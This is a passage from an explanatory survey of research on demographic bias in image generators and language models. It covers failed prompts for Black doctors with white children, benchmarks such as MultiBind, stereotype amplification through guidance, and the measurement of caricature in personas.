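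The team also asked for traditional African healers helping white children. Of 152 pictures, 25 showed white men in beads and boldly patterned clothes. A model is unlikely to draw white men by default for "traditional African healer". The only colour word in one of the prompts, "Traditional African healer is helping poor and sick white children", is "white", so the model probably applied that word to the healer. Just one picture in the whole experiment showed a Black figure caring for a white child. It came from the healer prompts, and the child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces, which Alenichev called a caricature of African dress.

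Alenichev told NPR that this was not a rigorous study. The published accounts include no results for the reverse request, a white doctor with Black children, so it is unclear how much of the error depends on which race is assigned to which role. Later work by the same three researchers complicates the idea that Midjourney simply restores a racial hierarchy. *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (Africa Is Country, 2024) reports that Black people appeared as the traders in 96 of 100 pictures when Midjourney 5.2 was given the prompt "British slave trader". For "British slave owner" the figure was 81 of 100, and "British Empire colonizes Africa" produced Black colonisers alongside Black colonised people.

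None of these prompts named a race, so the results are not failures to follow demographic instructions. The associations of "slave" and "Africa" seem to have spread to whoever was in the picture, since a model reproducing the historical hierarchy would have made the traders white. The same process would explain why the children were so often Black when "African" was meant to describe the doctor. It doesn't explain the 6% of pictures with white doctors, which most likely come from a learned image of white doctors in Africa.

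### Later attempts at the same scene

In March 2024, Axbom's *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* reported six attempts at the photojournalism prompt in a free web version of Stable Diffusion, none of which produced the scene. Shortening the prompt to "Black African doctor and white child" still produced a Black child. "Black African doctor and white European child" gave the right races but put the doctor's white coat and stethoscope on the child, which shows that occupation, like race, can land on the wrong person. When Axbom added "sick" to the same prompt, the child was Black again.

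A reader then suggested "black doctor treating blonde European child hospital", which worked in Adobe Firefly, though the doctor had blonde highlights. The word "blonde" also helped in Stable Diffusion, but after Axbom added "in Africa", the next picture showed a Black child with blonde hair. Single pictures can't establish how often any wording works, but these show how much one more word can change the result, and that words about illness and place matter as well as words about race.

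Alenichev returned to the problem at a panel discussion in February 2026. Sadki (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, reports that Midjourney again failed to draw Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children from a plain request. A complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but over successive iterations the doctor became white and the children Black. Sadki, who was also on the panel, gives no counts or version number, so the report is evidence that Midjourney still could not produce the scene reliably, but it does not show how much the model had improved since 2023.

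In a larger study from the same year, *'We can see a savage'*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2026) had Midjourney caption pictures instead of generating them. They collected more than 3,800 captions for 100 archival photographs of "human zoos", colonial-era exhibitions of people, and judged that 54.5% of the captions erased the culture of the people shown. The study documents colonial associations in Midjourney's captions, but it did not repeat the doctor experiment.

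### An Asian man with a white wife

On 3 April 2024, The Verge published reporter Mia Sato's test of Meta's image generator. PetaPixel's *Meta's AI Image Generator Is Horrible at Generating Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) recounts that Sato tried dozens of times to get a mixed-race couple or pair of friends, with prompts such as "Asian man and Caucasian friend" and "Asian man and white wife", but the generator kept returning two Asian people. PetaPixel also got Asian couples when it tried "Asian man with white wife".

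Sato succeeded once, with a prompt for an Asian woman and a Caucasian husband. The technology outlet VentureBeat notes that the picture showed a young, light-skinned Asian woman with a noticeably older man. One success among dozens of informal attempts is too little evidence to conclude that this combination worked because it fits a stereotype.

When asked for an "Asian man and white wife," Meta's generator usually left out one of the two races, a failure called dominance. A swap would have produced a white man and an Asian wife, who are still a mixed-race couple.

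One possible explanation is that captions seldom mention that someone is white, as Fraser and colleagues argued about defaults, so "white" and "Caucasian" might have too little effect to compete with "Asian". But the problem also occurred when the prompt didn't mention white people. RetailWire reported that a request for a Black woman with her Asian friend produced two Black women.

Word order fits these failures better. In every failed prompt that these reports quote, the race named first replaced the other, as it did with the Black doctors and white children. But word order can't fully explain the failures, because RetailWire also describes a successful picture for "a Black Jewish man and his Asian wife", in which the man wore a yarmulke and the woman was Asian. A good check would be to reverse the order and ask for "a white woman and her Asian husband".

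A week after Sato's article, Samson reported in *Meta's AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* that the generator could now draw such a couple but still failed with certain prompts. Tests this small can't show whether the generator had been fixed or Samson's wording just happened to work better.

### MultiBind

Tian and colleagues measured these errors systematically, using reference photographs in place of short descriptions. Their benchmark, MultiBind, contains 508 real photographs showing 1,527 people in groups of two to four. For each photograph, the generator receives a separate picture of each person in a standard pose, a picture of the empty background, and a prompt averaging 474 words that describes "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on. It must then reconstruct the original photograph, taking faces and clothing from the reference pictures and poses and facial expressions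 from the text.

The evaluation matches the people in the generated picture to those in the photograph, and then computes how much each generated person i resembles each original person j. Since some people look alike to begin with, it subtracts the resemblance between the originals:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \mathrm{sim}(\text{generated}_i, \text{original}_j) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{original}_i, \text{original}_j)$$

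Suppose A and B have a facial similarity of 0.3 in the photograph, and the generated A has a similarity of 0.5 to the original B. The increase of 0.2 means the generated A looks more like B than the original A did. If the increase exceeds a threshold set with the help of human labels, the evaluation counts A as confused with B. A separate threshold determines whether the generated A still resembles the original A.

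These yes-or-no results define the patterns. Dominance means everyone resembles the same person, and blending means someone resembles at least two people. A swap means at least one person resembles someone else, while nobody resembles two people and no two people resemble the same one. This is looser than the everyday meaning of "swap" because it includes pictures where A looks like B and B looks like nobody. The patterns can overlap. If A resembles both A and B while B resembles only B, the picture counts as both blending and dominance by B.

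| Generator | Clothing and appearance: swap | Face: swap | Face: dominance | Face: blending | Face: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 25.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 24.4% | 4.9% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 14.5% | 53.7% | 5.3% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 2.9% | 11.6% | 3.7% | 15.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 22.9% | 17.1% | 11.7% | 31.5% | 20.1% |
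| OmniGen2 | 18.9% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 27.5% |

Drift is the percentage of people affected, while the other columns give percentages of pictures. The first three generators, all closed commercial systems, rarely swapped people's appearance. Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model, did so in more than a fifth of its pictures. All six had more trouble with faces. Even Nano Banana Pro, which did best overall, blended faces in a quarter of its pictures, although 84% of its individual faces passed. A single blended face counts against the whole picture, and most pictures contain three or four people. HunyuanImage-3.0 had the lowest rate of face blending, but only because so many of its faces no longer resembled anyone.

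Some of the recorded swaps may be errors in position. The evaluation normally matches people from left to right, so if a generator draws two people perfectly but in the wrong order, the result counts as a swap. This is a real mistake because the prompts specify where people stand, but it is different from putting one person's jacket on the other.

MultiBind's face and clothing scores show that generators can mix people up even when each person has a separate picture and a labelled description. But MultiBind doesn't test whether a race or gender named in text is applied to the right person, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often "a Black doctor and a white boy" would fail. That prompt could be easier because it is much shorter and has no reference pictures that could interfere with each other, or harder because it gives the generator far less information about each person. The benchmark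 also doesn't measure stereotypes, so the mix-ups could be random.

Facial expression is the closest comparison to race and age because it has to come from the text. Nano Banana Pro gave 95.3% of people the right expression without copying anyone else's, and blended expressions in 9.4% of its pictures. OmniGen2 blended them in 50.2% and put one person's expression on everyone in 19.5%. Drift was at most 2.1% for any generator, so almost all expression errors involved confusion between people. If race and age behave like expressions, the best commercial generators should now usually assign them correctly in small groups, while weaker open models should often apply one person's attributes to others. But a smile has no strong link to an occupation, so this comparison leaves out the effect that stereotypes can add.

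### Assigning race, gender or age by text

Other tests of pictures with several people cover parts of the problem. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) uses prompts for up to five people performing an action. Open generators often drew the wrong number of people, which may leave an attribute with no one to apply to. The benchmark also found age, race and gender biases in several methods, but its text-to-image task scores the number of people and their actions. The Paired Stereotype Test puts two people with differently stereotyped roles in one picture, but does not specify their genders.

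The evaluation in *MultiCompose* (2026) comes closest to what a demographic test would need. Its prompts assign colours, materials, clothes and objects to two or three people. The program crops the picture to each person, and a multimodal language model checks whether that person has an attribute meant for someone else. This leakage makes up half of the error score, because one leaked attribute can spoil several people at once. The same procedure could check "elderly" or "Black" in place of "red jacket", as long as the people in the prompt have different attributes. Running each prompt again with the attributes swapped would show whether the errors favour a stereotype.

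## When the picture adds stereotypes nobody asked for

A picture of the Black woman doctor counts towards the success rate even if the generator has moved her to a village clinic. To catch this kind of backfire, researchers use prompts that differ only in the demographic word and compare everything else in the resulting pictures (dress, setting, wealth, apparent age, sexualisation).

### Marked and unmarked groups

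Linguists call a category unmarked when speakers take it for granted and marked when they signal it explicitly. People who say "nurse" for a woman and "male nurse" for a man are marking the man. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) describes how sociologists extended the idea from grammar to social groups, where whiteness and masculinity are often unstated norms. *Marked Personas* (2023) found that language models also mark groups, by using stereotyped vocabulary in the character descriptions they generate. In pictures, extra clothing, scenery and props do the marking.

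*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) measured markedness in CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The researchers checked whether CLIP matched each photograph of a white face more closely with "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a white person". The unmarked caption, which doesn't mention race, was the closer match for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in three collections. In two of the collections, it was the closer match significantly less often for the other race and gender categories. White is therefore the unmarked race only by comparison, since even white faces matched the caption naming their race about half the time.

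Training data offers a partial explanation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in a large collection of captioned web pictures. About 28% appeared white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, and the race of more than half was unclear. Men outnumbered women by 42% to 35%. Only 17% of the pictures showed both men and women, and a web caption describes the whole picture rather than one person in it. A model trained on these pictures and captions can therefore learn to associate a gender word with a setting, such as a kitchen or a football pitch.

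In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) examined what kind of person Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts by default. They generated 50 front-facing pictures for each of 136 prompts and used CLIP to compare the sets, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pictures of "a person" had a similarity score of 0.77 with pictures of "a person from the USA" and 0.31 with pictures of "a person from Papua New Guinea". CLIP is itself biased, but its scores agreed closely with the researchers' manual comparisons.

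### When a difference is a stereotype

Adding a demographic word to a prompt should change some things in the picture. If a user asks for a wedding in India and the generator draws a white gown and a grey suit every time, it isn't following part of the prompt. A harder case is a set of twenty pictures that all show a bride in red with heavy gold jewellery. Any one of them could show a real wedding, but the set leaves out Christian brides in white, registry office weddings and families who couldn't afford the jewellery.

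Such a set exaggerates a feature if it shows that feature more often than it occurs in reality. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for occupations, using US government statistics. By its CLIP-based measure, 99% of the software developers that Stable Diffusion drew were white, compared with 56% of real ones. Those prompts named no group, so the result describes the model's default output, but the same comparison would work for weddings if there were data on what brides in India wear.

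Usually no such count exists, and the next best check is whether the pictures vary. If every picture of a group shares a feature that varies among its real members, the generator is flattening the group, which means depicting varied people with a narrow set of features. This check requires many pictures per prompt, because one picture of a bride in red can't show whether the generator also produces brides in other colors.

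### How guidance can exaggerate

Guidance, the setting that pushes a picture towards what distinguishes its prompt, can take a feature that is only somewhat more common in a group and put it in nearly every picture of that group. Suppose 20% of the training pictures captioned with a certain group show traditional dress. A picture's fit is the probability that it has this caption rather than another. Traditional dress strongly suggests this caption, so those pictures have a fit of 0.9. The rest show people in jeans or office clothes who could appear under many captions, so they have a fit of 0.3.

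Without extra guidance (w = 1 in the earlier formula), an ideal generator would show traditional dress 20% of the time. At w = 4, it weights the captioned pictures by the cube of their fit. The power is three because selecting pictures with this caption already accounts for one factor of fit. The new share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^3}{0.2 \times 0.9^3 + 0.8 \times 0.3^3} = \frac{0.1458}{0.1674} \approx 87\%.$$

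At w = 7, the setting Dai and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3, the share would exceed 99%. The exaggeration comes entirely from the ratio between the two fits. If traditional dress and jeans fitted the caption equally well, the share would stay at 20% at any setting. Guidance would therefore change the pictures less for groups whose pictures closely resemble pictures in general than for groups with one highly distinctive feature.

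This is an idealisation, because guidance aims at the reweighted distribution but doesn't strictly sample from it (*Angle Domain Guidance*, 2025). *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) proves that two standard ways of running the denoising steps can produce different distributions, neither of which is the reweighted one. The fit is also idealised because, according to *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026), the network's two predictions define a true probability of the caption only if they are consistent with each other, which training doesn't guarantee.

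Real guidance may exaggerate more than the arithmetic suggests. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) compared guided samples with the reweighted ideal and found that the guided samples bunched together more tightly as guidance increased. At high settings, some also landed where the original data had almost nothing. The 87% therefore illustrates the direction of the effect and isn't a forecast. A direct test would repeat one nationality prompt at several guidance settings and count how often the clothes appear. The studies below vary the prompt instead, so they can't show how much of an added stereotype comes from guidance.

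### Nationality, wealth and sexualisation

Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a photo of an American man with his car" and changed only the nationality. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian and Iraqi men's cars were broken or in bad condition. Prompts for "an Ethiopian man" often produced people who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce scenes of war.

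They then asked for the opposite of the stereotype. "An African man and his fancy house" and "an African man and his mansion" still produced a hut or a broken structure. Adding "wealthy" put the man in a Western suit but didn't change the house. The prompt "a white poor person" mostly produced people with dark skin, some with blue eyes, so the stereotype of poverty overrode the requested race. A Google image search found a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house, which makes it less likely that the scene was missing from the web.

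OpenAI's DALL-E had similar problems, even though the company had added safeguards against bias. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it drew visibly disabled people who seemed to be listening to someone else lead. As with the mansion, the images showed the requested attribute but left out another part of the prompt. The problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde". When one prompt put an African man and an American man next to the same house, the house was in good condition.

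Bianchi and colleagues chose these prompts to show striking cases, so the results don't establish how often such pictures occur. They tested household objects more systematically, generating 100 pictures per prompt. Of the pictures generated from "a photo of a front door", 99% were closer to those for "a front door in North America" than to those for the Asian or African version, as were 96% of the kitchen pictures in the equivalent comparison. Adding "in Africa" changed the objects most and made them look poor.

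Ghosh and Caliskan found a strong pattern of sexualisation by accident. Stable Diffusion's safety filter kept replacing pictures of women from Latin American countries with black squares, so they ran a separate detector over all the pictures. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for "sexy", a category for sexually explicit but not pornographic images.

| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
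| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

Prompts for men averaged 0.04. The researchers describe the result as the sexualisation of women of colour, but Ethiopian and Japanese women scored below British women. The scores fit a narrower claim about Latin American women and, to a lesser extent, Indian women. The filter had already removed 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, which probably lowered those countries' scores.

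The numbers are more useful as a ranking than as probabilities. For most countries, the average scores for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to more than one, which is impossible if the detector's five category scores sum to one. The detector could also be biased in whose pictures it rates as sexy. However, Ghosh and Caliskan's inspection of the pictures supports the ranking. American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

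The same pictures showed some evidence of flattening. Similarity scores among pictures for one prompt had a variance of 0.10 to 0.12 for countries such as the USA, the UK and Germany, but below 0.01 for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Ghosh and Caliskan interpret the low variances as a sign of homogeneous depiction.

### Clothes and objects that change with a gender word

Clothing is where added detail is hardest to judge, since men and women do dress differently on average. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, therefore measured "differences" and avoided calling them bias. They combined "a man" and "a woman" with 16 activities, such as riding a bike, and had crowd workers check the pictures for 15 items of clothing. Their GEP score (for gender presentation differences) is the average gap across the n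 items:

$$\mathrm{GEP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lvert f_{w,j} - f_{m,j} \rvert$$

Here f_{w,j} is the share of pictures prompted with "a woman" that contain item j, and f_{m,j} is the share for "a man". A score of 0.07 means that the two shares differ by an average of seven percentage points per item. The researchers calculated the score once with prompts that didn't specify clothing and once with prompts that named each item, as in "a man in boots".

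| Generator | GEP, clothing left open | GEP, clothing named |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because most items rarely appear unless the prompt names them. CogView2 scores lowest because its pictures were poor and contained little recognisable clothing. The gaps between women and men mostly follow convention, with more dresses on women and more suits on men. Jeans are an exception, since DALL-E 2 drew them more often on women and Stable Diffusion more often on men. Real differences in dress can't explain both results, so at least one generator learned a quirk of its training data.

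Naming the clothes widened the gap because the generators could draw some of them on only one gender. All three generators failed to draw men in dresses, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion struggled to draw women in ties. These are failures to follow the prompt, regardless of how common such outfits are. DALL-E 2 drew jeans, shorts and suits on both genders at least 97% of the time when asked.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, studied all the objects in the scene, not only clothes. They took captions such as "person looks at the falling balloons", replaced "person" with "man" or "woman", and generated all three images from the same starting noise. They used about 73,000 such triplets and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and had a program list the objects in each picture. For each object, they calculated the share of its appearances that came from the masculine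 prompts, so 0.5 means it appeared equally often with masculine and feminine prompts.

When Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated pictures from Flickr30k captions, the score was 0.91 for a baseball team and 0.86 for a golfer, but 0.31 for a child, 0.22 for salad and 0.11 for a family. The gender word had added a child or a sport that the caption did not mention. Wu and colleagues note that linking women with dresses may be harmless while linking women with kitchens is not, and their score doesn't distinguish the two. Individual scores can also be wrong. In one set of pictures, the program found cocktail dresses only in those from masculine prompts, which looks like a labelling error.

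Most objects named in the prompt appeared equally often for men and women, and the significant differences were among objects the generator added by itself. This seems to contradict the GEP results, where naming an item widened the gap. Much of the discrepancy comes from the prompts. Wu and colleagues used ordinary captions, whose most common objects include guitars, umbrellas and horses, while Zhang and colleagues combined every garment with both genders, including men with dresses. Naming an object seems to make it appear about equally often for men and women unless the generator strongly associates it with one gender.

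### Objects for women, men and other groups

Newer studies, using different tests, have found added stereotypes in later generators. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested pictures of objects without people, using prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". They generated 20 pictures for each combination of eight everyday objects, nine demographic groups and five generators. A vision-language model recorded eight visual features per picture, such as colour and body type, and its labels matched a human checker's 92% of the time.

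Naming a demographic group in the prompt often replaced an object's usual color or type with a different one. GPT Image-1 drew silver toasters by default, but 90% of its toasters for women were light pink. Its teddy bears were mostly tan by default but chocolate brown in all 20 pictures for Black people, and its cars changed from sedans to hatchbacks in all 20 pictures for young adults. The researchers found 109 such shifts, in which one feature dominated the pictures from the plain prompt and a different one dominated those from the demographic prompt. None came from the older generator SDXL, though more than half of its pictures violated the instruction to show a single product and no people.

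The objects in the pictures also change less when the prompt names some groups than others. On a scale where 0 means no change from the plain prompt, pictures of middle-aged people averaged 0.22 and pictures of white people 0.23, compared with 0.30 for elderly people and 0.30 for women. The order varied between generators, and for Qwen-Image and SDXL, pictures of men were closest to those from the plain prompt.

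The best-known figure from this work is less informative than the shifts. Choi and colleagues report 852 cases, or 26.6%, in which all 20 pictures shared the same value of a feature. That percentage matches a total of 3,200 combinations of generator, object, prompt and feature, including prompts that name no group. The total also includes features such as background text, which could easily be absent from all 20 pictures for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

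A prompt for "a laptop for women" also differs from the others in this section because it names a buyer, not a person in the picture. The user presumably wants the design to reflect the buyer somehow, and the larger keys that GPT Image-1 often drew for elderly people may be useful. Choi and colleagues accept that real preferences differ but object to outputs that exaggerate them. Flux 2 Pro made all 20 of its laptops for women rose gold, which is hard to defend as a reflection of what women buy. When asked for a "cup for women", Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro drew menstrual cups. The researchers regard this as bias overriding the object, but their most extreme example is weaker evidence because the phrase also describes that product.

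In a test of three image generators on cars and sofas, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 31% on average. Only Flux 2 Pro also produced more varied pictures within each group. GPT Image-1 replaced its two fixed car designs, one for men and one for women, with a single design for both.

Choi and colleagues later repeated the audit on Google's 2026 generator, Nano Banana 2, using cars and laptops. All 20 laptops for women were again rose gold, while the plain prompt produced silver ones, so this finding also applies to a current model. The results on nationality, sexualisation by country and gendered clothing come from generators released in 2022, and none of the newer audits described here repeated those tests.

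### Beauty standards and emergencies

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied appearance in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, whose developers say they trained it only on "safe for work" pictures. The prompts combined "man", "woman" or "non-binary person" with a trait such as "deep wrinkles" or "a straight nose". Sixty women and non-binary social media users in the UK rated 1,200 of the 5,984 pictures, with three people rating each one.

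Raters chose one of the three lightest of six skin types in 86.5% of cases and an age between 18 and 34 in 74%. Few prompts named a skin colour or an age, so these figures mainly reflect default output. About 22% of ratings fell in the more sexualised half of the scale, although the prompts described noses, lips and hair. Raters agreed fairly well on skin tone and age, moderately on sexualisation and poorly on wealth.

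Dinkar and colleagues also report that unflattering traits led to more sexualised pictures, and that non-binary people with such traits looked younger than women. The differences are about half a point on six- or seven-point scales, and their direction needs checking. The researchers used the statsmodels software, which subtracts the first group in a comparison from the second. If their published table keeps that order, its signs imply the opposite of both claims. This doesn't affect the overall shares for skin tone, age and sexualisation.

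A demographic word in a prompt can also change what the person in the image does. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators, including GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 5 and Qwen-Image-2, on scenes such as a fire, a car accident and a fall on a subway platform. The prompts specified a bystander's gender, age or skin tone, but not the person's reaction. Three multimodal models voted on whether the bystander was helping, for example by reaching out or calling for assistance.

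Across the generators, men helped in 61.5% of pictures and women in 55.6%. This gap of about six points could be due to chance, because the 4,200 emergency pictures cover ten prompts per scene, which leaves only about 420 pictures for each gender if each has one prompt. Age and skin tone showed no simple hierarchy either. Older people helped most often (64.9%), although the researchers write that middle-aged people did, and dark-skinned people helped more often (66.9%) than light-skinned people (62.8%).

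Individual generators differed far more than the averages suggest. With Seedream 5, one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other, while with GPT-Image-1.5 the two rates were within about 8% of each other. Men probably helped more in some generators or scenes and women in others, because the pooled gap would be larger if men had helped more everywhere. Specifying a bystander's gender in Seedream 5 may therefore produce a very different scene, but the experiment doesn't support a general rule that image generators draw women as passive.

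Tang and colleagues also tried to remove the gender gap in two open generators. They trained one extra token on pictures in which male and female bystanders behaved alike, then added it to the prompt. The token reduced the gap in helping by 78% in FLUX.1-dev but only 16% in Qwen-Image-2512. Written instructions to be fair, which need no training, reduced it by 27% and 5%.

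## When language models are told to write as or about a group

A prompt to a language model can include demographic terms in three ways. A user can ask the model to describe an elderly Korean fisherman or to answer questions as if it were one. The user can also be such a fisherman and mention his age and nationality while asking for help.

Written descriptions of a group backfire much as pictures do, by adding unrequested stereotyped details. A model told to answer as a fisherman is imitating real people, so its answers should resemble theirs in content and variety, and the role shouldn't make it worse at arithmetic. The model can also drop part of the role. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models told to write as someone with a particular opinion sometimes substituted the opinion stereotypical of that person's group.

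When the fisherman is the user, his age and nationality should change the answer only where they are relevant. Age can matter for medical advice, but neither should affect how to sort a list in Python. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examines this issue in programming. It varies how closely the prompt ties a demographic identity to the coding task, and looks for traces of that identity in the model's intermediate reasoning and output. Most of the measurements so far concern descriptions and role-play.

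### Finding the words that mark a group

*Marked Personas* compares descriptions of different groups generated from the same prompts. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They ran six prompts 15 times on each model for each of 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender, producing 2,700 descriptions.

They treated white people and men as the unmarked groups, and searched for words that were unusually common in the other descriptions. For each word w, the method calculates

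$$z_w = \frac{\log o_{w,A} - \log o_{w,B}}{\sigma_w}$$

Here o_{w,A} is the odds of the word in descriptions of group A, o_{w,B} is its odds in descriptions of the unmarked group, and σ_w is the uncertainty of the difference, which is large for rare words. The method also pulls both odds towards the word's frequency in the other texts, so one chance appearance has little effect. A word distinguishes the group if z is above 1.96. For a combined group such as Asian women, the word must pass this threshold against both descriptions of white people and descriptions of men, compared separately.

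The words that most distinguished descriptions of Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". For Latina women they included "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and for Middle Eastern people, "religious" and "headscarf". For nonbinary people, the words were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity" and "norms". None of the top words was negative, so a filter for insults would not have caught them.

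Some distinguishing words are accurate. Many Black women have coily hair, so the method would flag "coily" even in a varied and realistic set of descriptions. Words about character, such as the "strength" and "resilience" that distinguished descriptions of Black women, are better evidence of stereotyping because no physical difference explains them.

The researchers also compared the generated texts with self-descriptions that Black and white Americans had written from a similar prompt. The generated texts were more stereotypical, as measured by a list of known stereotypes. The list is a crude measure, though. GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the Black stereotype list than its Black personas did, partly because it described white people as tall and athletic too.

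Newer models show the same patterns. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, repeated the method on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models again mentioned resilience when describing themselves as Black people, heritage when describing themselves as members of non-white groups, and faith when describing themselves as Middle Eastern people. The two largest Llama and Gemma models did worst.

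Lutz and colleagues also varied how the prompt conveyed the group. It could name the group ("a Hispanic woman") or imply it with a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"), and it could assign the role directly or present the details as answers in an interview. Surnames and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, about 99% of the self-descriptions were in a language other than English, compared with almost none in the interview format. But using surnames can cause other errors. A prompt with the surname Jeanbaptiste, which is associated with Black Americans, produced a history enthusiast from Paris.

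OpenAI's models haven't steadily improved either. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of the characters that models invent, the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series had higher average bias scores than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This score measures how strongly a character's features go together, so it isn't directly comparable with counts of marked words.

### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Unlike a self-description, a forum comment on a topic such as computers doesn't have to be about the person writing it. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) measured how much identity displaces the topic in such comments. They had GPT-4 write 100 comments for each combination of a persona, such as "a nonbinary person", and a topic. For comparison, they also generated comments on the topic by an unspecified "person" and comments by the persona on no particular topic.

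A classifier first tries to tell the persona's comments from the unspecified person's. If it can't, there is no caricature. If it can, the program finds the words that distinguish the two reference sets and uses their vectors to define a direction V, which runs from the topic to the persona. The exaggeration score shows where the persona's comments lie along it:

$$E = \frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}{\cos(S_p, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}$$

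Here S_{p,t} is the set of comments by persona p on topic t, S_t and S_p are the reference sets, and the cosines are average similarities. A score of 0 means the comments resemble anyone's comments on the topic, and a score of 1 means they resemble what the model writes for the persona when given no topic.

When GPT-4 was told to comment on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, it focused on identity, whereas it discussed the topic when told to write as a "person". In the forum setting, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions, so asking a more detailed question may reduce caricature.

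A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Women had low scores, yet when no topic was set, the comments GPT-4 wrote as "a woman" included praise for a new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues used no comments by real people, so it's impossible to tell from a high score whether real members of the group would mention their identity less often.

### Language models in place of human participants

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of people in surveys and product tests, naming a demographic group in the prompt to get that group's views. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities in the United States. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B in the summer of 2023, collecting 100 free-text answers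 from each model for every identity and question.

Some participants (insiders) wrote as themselves, while others (outsiders) imitated a group they didn't belong to. Each of the four models' output was compared with both sets of answers on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per question. On the question of what it is like to be a member of the group in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The 24 results are not independent, because all six measures analyse the same texts.

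On political questions, the models sounded more like outsiders than members of the group in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, but in only 15 of 48 for white people. When GPT-4 was told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic.

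Wang and colleagues attribute this to online writing, where people seldom state their own demographics and text that names a group often comes from people outside it. This could explain the result for white people, who rarely mention their own race. It also fits the finding that prompts with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts with the label "Black man" did.

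The answers also varied less than the participants' for nearly every group, model and measure. A set of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three of five categories. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't fix this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote gibberish, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

The researchers attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the usual training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, which would preserve the data's variety. Later training to follow instructions probably contributes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) measured how evenly open models spread their probability across five answers, from 0 for a single answer to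 1 for an even spread. The average was 0.92 for models without instruction training and 0.27 for models with it.

### The same average with different answers

An average can hide this loss of variety. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that complains about old men telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it is from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Llama 70B also rated it, with and without a gender in the prompt.

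| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Llama, no gender | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.5 |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.5 |
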